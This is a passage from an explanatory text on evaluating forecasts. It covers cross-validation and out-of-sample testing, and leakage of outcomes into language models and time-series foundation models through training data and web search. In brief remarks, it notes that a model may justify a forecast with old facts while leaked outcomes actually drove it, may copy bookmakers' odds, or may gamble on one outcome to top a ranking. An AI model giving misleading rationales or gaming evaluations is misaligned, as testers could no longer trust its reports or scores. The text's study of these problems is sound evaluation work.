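Nadeau and Bengio proposed a simple correction in 2003. It assumes that the correlation between fold results equals the share of data held out, which is 0.2 for five folds. For the invented tournament scores, this makes the standard error 1.5 times as large and lowers t from 1.76 to 1.17. The 95% interval widens to about −0.0033 to 0.0081. The assumed correlation is a convention and may be too high or too low. In Zeng and colleagues' main simulations, the false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 44% of settings with ten folds and 19% of those with five.

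Their own test, SHARP, splits the data at random into two halves and cross-validates within each. The halves share no observations, so their results are independent, and repeating the split many times makes it possible to estimate both the variance and the correlation. SHARP kept false positives near 5% in nearly all settings. But it tests models trained on less than half the data, and with five tournaments one half would contain only two. Forecasters with so few events can report both the ordinary and the corrected intervals. The evidence is weak if the conclusion depends on which interval they use.

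### Do held-out comparisons waste data?

Some econometricians object to comparing models with forward tests at all. To find out whether an input has predictive value, a forecaster can instead fit the larger model to the whole record and test the input's coefficient. A forward test has less power because it does not score the early observations and bases its first forecasts on imprecise coefficients. Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that this lower power can explain why many inputs pass full-sample tests but fail forward ones, a pattern usually attributed to spurious full-sample results.

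In a 2002 version of their paper, Inoue and Kilian show that full-sample and out-of-sample tests both have the correct error rate in large samples if the forecaster uses the right thresholds. Adding a useless input improves the fit, but ordinary t-tests and F-tests already allow for that. In their simulations with a single candidate input, the full-sample tests always had more power than the forward and split-sample tests. A one-sided t-test had the greatest advantage, because it lets the forecaster use a theory about the direction of the effect. They also point out that researchers can search for a model with good forward scores, so forward tests need the same allowance for searching as full-sample tests.

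Diebold agrees with much of this, although the DM test he developed with Mariano made such comparisons popular. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), he writes that simpler and more compelling full-sample procedures exist for comparing models, and calls the idea that forward tests are the best insurance against overfitting "largely false". The DM test was meant for comparing forecasts rather than models. If the forecasts come from a survey or a bookmaker, every outcome is already held out, so no data are wasted.

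Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, reply that useless inputs are less likely to appear useful in a forward test than on the data used to fit the model. Such inputs lower the squared error on the fitted data but tend to raise it on new data. They set the required improvement so that one set of four useless inputs, chosen in advance, would reach it 5% of the time on the fitted data. A researcher had to search all 4,845 ways of choosing four inputs from 20 to have the same chance of reaching that improvement on new data.

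This protection and the loss of power both arise because a larger model has to make up for its own estimation error before it can outscore a smaller one. A stricter threshold in a full-sample test could provide similar protection and might keep more power. But the right threshold depends on how many models the researcher tried, which readers rarely know. The handicap in a forward test doesn't require knowing that number, so the reply is stronger for someone reading a published result than for a researcher who has kept a full record of the search.

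The two sides also disagree about structural breaks. Inoue and Kilian argue that if an input helped for only part of the record, a full-sample F-test will still detect it given enough data, while a forward test may miss it. The exception is an effect that reverses and cancels out, which they consider unlikely. Hansen and Timmermann answer that forward scores show when a method worked and when it failed, and Diebold also accepts this use. Suppose a formula using rainfall lowers the baker's squared error by 0.5 a week for 60 weeks, then raises it by 0.5 a week for the 20 weeks after a rival opens. The average improvement over the 80 weeks is 0.25, and a full-sample test may correctly find that rainfall mattered. The scores in date order show that the baker should stop using the formula. The baker can see the break only after it has happened, but soon enough to prevent many later errors.

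Clark and McCracken propose a compromise in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* (2009). Their test uses the whole record, but checks whether the data determine an input's coefficient precisely enough for the input to improve forecasts. In the baker's case, with 50 days of data, it would reject temperature as an input even if temperature had a real effect. The test works as long as the relationship between the input and the outcome is stable.

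Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both full-sample and forward results, and are suspicious of a model that forecasts well but fits the full sample poorly. This is good advice for regressions, but a random forest or a neural network usually has no coefficient to test and can fit its training data almost perfectly, so comparing such models still depends on held-out scores.

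## Testing language models on questions already resolved

In all three schemes, the forecaster refits the model for each forecast origin or left-out event, using data that exclude the outcome. A tester can't do this with a large language model. Its developer has already trained it, at great expense, on text from much of the internet up to a date called the training cutoff. Suppose a tester in 2026 asks such a model for the probability, as of the day before the match, that Argentina will win the 2022 World Cup final. The training text contained thousands of reports on the match, which have shaped the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Moving the forecast origin, leaving out the tournament or telling the model to ignore later events doesn't change those weights.

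Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer, and a page written after the forecast origin can reveal the outcome even if the model's weights contain nothing about it. Using only questions that resolved after the training cutoff keeps the outcome out of the weights but not out of the search results.

### Clues in questions, search results and cutoff dates

A question's inclusion in a test can also reveal its answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a tester in 2025 already has the answer, it must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark they examined had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. Testers can avoid this by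 keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed any of the possible answers by the date of the test.

Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event have a related fault. One such set includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked unless a body had been found there. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set right.

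Date filters in search engines are unreliable because publishers edit old pages, add current sidebars to them or give them the wrong date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to pages from January to September 2024, they got a page dated 14 January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October. The order of the results can also reveal later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Searching a stored collection of old pages by simple keyword matching would avoid both problems, but the results would probably be worse.

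A model may also know about events after its stated training cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, but the model correctly dated a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November after Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a November visit. A tester can allow a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or use only questions that resolved after the model's release, because developers rarely change the weights after that.

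### Estimating how much the weights leak

Many researchers check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can fail a model that has no leak. They used 1,646 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and ordered them by the time between the resolution date and the model's cutoff. Each question comes with a crowd forecast saved before the outcome, which measures its difficulty without any leak. The score is the crowd's squared error minus the model's:

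s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²

Here c is the crowd's probability, P is the model's, and Y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Higher is better. The squared error of a probability is called the Brier score.

Zhang and Stadie first tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff. Four of the five still did better on the earlier half of the questions, by as much as 0.061. No outcome could have been in the training text, so they attribute the gap to a model having more relevant information about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones.

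They also proved that scores alone can't separate leakage from recency. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on questions that resolved before its cutoff. Without leakage, its score might have been anywhere from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible score, so leakage could have improved it by anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding more questions does not narrow this range. The tester needs outside information, and there are two main ways to get it.

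One way to test for a leak is to check whether accuracy drops suddenly at the training cutoff. The benefit of recent information should fade gradually, while the training text stops at a particular date, so a sudden drop there suggests a leak. This test requires an accurate cutoff date, and it estimates the leak only for questions close to that date.

The other way to estimate how much a leak inflates a model's score is to compare the model with a control that has no leak on any question. Suppose the model's Brier score worsens from 0.14 on questions resolved before its cutoff to 0.20 on those resolved after it. The control, an older model whose cutoff precedes all the questions, worsens from 0.17 to 0.19 on the same two sets. The control's change of 0.02 measures the effect of recency, so the remaining 0.04 of the model's change is the estimated inflation. Adding it to the measured 0.14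 gives an adjusted Brier score of 0.18. This method requires recency to affect both models' scores equally, although the models can differ in skill. A weak control that makes little use of recent information will make the leak look too large.

**Planted leaks.** To test these methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model further on 95 million tokens (words or parts of words). The text included news-style articles about 988 questions that resolved before April 2026. Both copies got the same text, except that the outcomes were removed from one copy's articles. The number of articles per question was random, from 0 to 64. On questions with no articles, the two copies had almost the same Brier score. The leak improved the score by about 0.01 with one article, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64.

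The gain was largest on hard questions. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, the error shrinks to 1 − w times its original size, and the squared error falls by a fraction w(2 − w). Moving halfway removes 75% of the squared error. A question with a large error without the leak therefore gains much more than an easy one. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

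The jump method found the leak at the right date but overestimated its size. It gave 0.052 for the leaky copy and 0.012 for the clean one, while the true average gain was 0.024 per question. The outcome was "no" in 83% of the planted articles, so the leaky copy also leaned towards "no" on later questions and did worse on them, which made the jump larger. Adding 0.052 to the measured Brier score would have overcorrected by 0.028, which is more than the leak itself. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a jump in a real model as a sign of contamination and do not use it to adjust the score.

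Their results for real models mostly show no detectable leak. Five models had looked contaminated, but none showed a significant gap when compared with a control. However, the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model, so it would probably have missed a leak as large as the average planted one. It would also miss a leak that raises scores equally before and after the date.

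GPT-5.5 was the exception. Compared with forecasts that two related models had made in real time, its score fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). However, only 60 of the 399 questions resolved before the cutoff, and changes at dates where none was expected were as large as 0.048. With other models as controls, the drop was 0.034 and not significant. These results are fairly good evidence that there was some leakage in GPT-5.5, but weak evidence of its size.

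### Dating the claims behind a forecast

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in the reasons a model gives for its forecast. They split each rationale into single factual claims, find the earliest date on which each claim was public, and mark it as leaked if that date is after the forecast origin. They weight each claim by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the forecast's score when the claim is added, over all the orders in which the claims could be added. The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total weight, ignoring signs. If three claims have weights of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.04 and only the second is leaked, the rate is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

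Their system for preventing leaks, TimeSPEC, works as follows:

1. Search for pages from before the origin and draft a forecast with a rationale.
2. Split the rationale into claims and date each one.
3. If any claim is too recent, search again and write a new draft.
4. Check the new draft in the same way.
5. Make the final forecast from only the question and the claims that passed.

The study compared four setups on 2,769 questions. Of these, 1,942 had resolved before the training cutoffs of all three models tested, so the models could have learned the answers in training. The table gives the leakage rate and Brier score on those questions.

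| Setup | Qwen3.5-35B: leakage | Brier | Kimi-K2.5: leakage | Brier | Claude Sonnet 4: leakage | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2% | 0.195 | 2.7% | 0.132 | 1.0% | 0.161 |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6% | 0.201 | 1.7% | 0.132 | 0.8% | 0.160 |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 0.146 | 8.9% | 0.122 | 4.7% | 0.158 |
| Search and claim checks (TimeSPEC) | 1.8% | 0.161 | 1.0% | 0.126 | 0.8% | 0.161 |

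Adding claim checks to date-filtered search reduced the leakage rate by 83% to 89% and worsened the Brier score by at most 0.015. The other 827 questions resolved after all three cutoffs, so any leak had to come through search. The leakage rate on these questions was at most 0.6% without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with date-filtered search, which confirms that the filters let a lot of later information through.

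The effect on accuracy depended on the task. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B ranked five stocks at a time by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, using only information from before the pandemic. The instruction alone scored 0.704 and TimeSPEC 0.613, on a scale where random ranking averages 0.5. For US Supreme Court rulings, where most of the useful evidence was available before the decision, the instruction alone scored 0.815 and TimeSPEC 0.818. For basketball salaries, TimeSPEC raised the score from 0.635 to 0.695, because comparable earlier contracts were more useful than the leaked information.

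Zhang and colleagues measure contamination by how much accuracy falls compared with unfiltered search. This assumes that the filter removes only leaked information, but it may also remove valid claims that it can't date precisely. For example, it treats a claim dated only "2023" as if it became public on 31 December. The method also assumes that the model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its forecast. A model trained on reports of an outcome could give that outcome a high probability and justify the forecast using only old facts. The final step uses the same model weights, which the researchers acknowledge still contain the leaked information, so the outcome could also affect how the model judges the approved claims. Leakage rates after filtering are low partly because the filter and the leakage measure classify claims in much the same way.

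### Foundation models for time series

Time-series foundation models have the same problem, with numbers instead of text. A developer trains one model on a large collection of series, and a user such as the baker gives it recent sales and gets a forecast without fitting anything. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 such models. Of 401 datasets, only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. Overlaps are hard to find because the same series may appear in two collections with a different name, scale or length.

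*TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 137 datasets with the documented training sources of six models. The overlap ranged from 12 datasets for TimesFM 2.0 to 132 for the first version of Moirai. This range is partly due to the choice of datasets, many of which came from a collection published for training such models.

Li and colleagues also tried to detect the overlap from a model's behaviour, reasoning that a model needs less adjustment to fit data it was trained on. Their best detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on contaminated and clean datasets) of only 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. It correctly classified 97% of cases as clean on a new benchmark assembled after the models' release, but they had set the threshold to avoid flagging clean datasets, and a detector that rarely flags any dataset will do well on clean ones.

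Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Aksu and colleagues compared the published Moirai models with versions trained on a new collection that excluded the test data. Only 0.1% of the test data had been in the original training set. On the affected datasets, the published models' average percentage error was lower by 4 percentage points for the small model, 13 for the medium and 34 for the large. The two training collections also differed in other ways, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap.

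Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect in Chronos, another family of models. They compared 299 stretches of daily rainfall, matched value by value to Chronos's training files, with 300 stretches from nearby gauges in the same years that were not in the files. The training stretches were slightly harder to forecast, including for five models from other families with no record of these gauges in their training data. After adjusting for difficulty, the data ruled out an advantage from training on a stretch of more than about 5% of the loss that Chronos minimises in training, or 5.7% if neighbouring gauges count as one unit. This assumes that the adjustment captures all other differences between the two groups of gauges.

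To find out why the effect was so small, Yang and colleagues trained the models further on data that included copies of other rainfall records. Most models had to process an exact copy between 8 and 80 times before the effect was detectable, whereas they estimate that Chronos's original training used each day of the rainfall records about once. The small Moirai showed no effect even after 320 exposures, which is consistent with the earlier experiment, where the small version gained least. Yang and colleagues could not test the large version because its training was unstable. The size of the leak therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and on how often its training repeats the data, so a small leak in Chronos does not imply a small one in Moirai.

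**Other series from the same period.** A foundation model can gain from training on other series that continue through the test period, just as the chain's model learned about one branch's future from another branch. Meyer and colleagues describe a test on Madrid's public transport that held out the metro series. The mean absolute error for the metro was 248 when the training data for buses, roads and trains continued through the test period, and 439 when those data stopped before it. This is close to a worst case, since nearly all the training series were strongly correlated with the metro.

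In their own experiment, they trained a small model on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices, and used it to forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, in 2020. Extending the training data for the seven indices through 2020, so that they overlapped the test period, reduced the average error up to 1 May from 217 to 190 points. The error fell in eight of ten training runs. After 1 May, the two versions of the model were about equally accurate. Because all ten runs covered the same crash, they show that such a leak is possible but not how large it usually is.

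### Models trained only up to a date

Some researchers train language models only on text from before a given date. Zhang and colleagues cite Time Machine GPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT as examples. This is the closest equivalent of an expanding-window test, but it requires a separate model for each forecast origin, so only people who can train models can run it. The training text must also be dated correctly. If an old web page was edited after the cutoff, the later information would leak into the weights, just as it leaks through search.

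These models can help test whether text available at a given time could have predicted an outcome, but they are less useful for testing a leading commercial model. Zhang and Stadie point out that a clean version of such a model would need a cutoff before every question in the backtest, which would make it too outdated to stand in for the original.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

A prospective test avoids these problems. Models can even be allowed to search, since any page they find is legitimate evidence. Meyer and colleagues recommend comparing models only on outcomes that come after the latest training date among them.

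Data from after a model's release are good for comparing models, but not for measuring how much leaked training data affected its earlier scores. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall after Chronos's release was easier to forecast than earlier rainfall at the same gauges. This difference was about twice as large as the difference between gauges in the training files and gauges outside them. Comparing scores from before and after the release would therefore have mostly measured a change in the rain.

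Researchers ran several prospective tests on the 2026 World Cup. The largest described here, *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), collected forecasts from seven language models for all 104 matches. Each model forecast every match at three different times, with and without web search, and with two kinds of prompt, for a total of 8,736 forecasts. The Brier score here is the sum of squared errors over win, draw and loss, so a forecast of one third for each always scores 0.667.

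| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| One third for each outcome | 0.667 |
| Seven models, a day before each match | 0.506–0.546 |
| Best model, with search, two hours before | 0.497 |
| Bookmakers' closing odds | 0.498 |

All seven models easily beat a weak baseline that gives every outcome the same probability. None of the differences between models was significant, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94, so seven models provide little more information than one. The best model matched the bookmakers, but it was the best of seven, and it may have used their odds. The models' explanations mentioned markets or odds 60 percentage points more often with web search than without it. Paleka and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison, because a model can match human forecasts by copying them, without any forecasting skill.

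Web search improved the average Brier score of forecasts made a day before the match from 0.535 to 0.512, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.004 to 0.040. This interval treats matches as independent. If the gains in different matches had a correlation of just 0.02, the interval would include zero.

In *AI World Cup 2026*, the ten assistants predicted between 42 and 46 of the 72 group-stage results correctly, compared with 41 for the rating-history model SIR. GPT-5.5 Thinking won the contest with 42 correct results, partly because it was the only one to choose Spain as champion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 46 right and came sixth. The same paper summarises a test in which four web-searching agents forecast every match and bet on it with virtual money. None of the four had a better Brier score than the betting market.

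However many models and prompts the researchers try, they are still testing on one tournament. All these comparisons depended on the same upsets and the same champion, so their agreement adds little evidence about the next World Cup. Testing on a single event can also favor models that gamble. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that picks one winner of an evenly balanced election and makes all its other political forecasts fit that result. It has a 50% chance of doing extremely well, so it may be more likely to top the ranking than a model that gives honest probabilities. This strategy is less likely to succeed when models are tested on several events. Schröder and colleagues are extending their test to league seasons.
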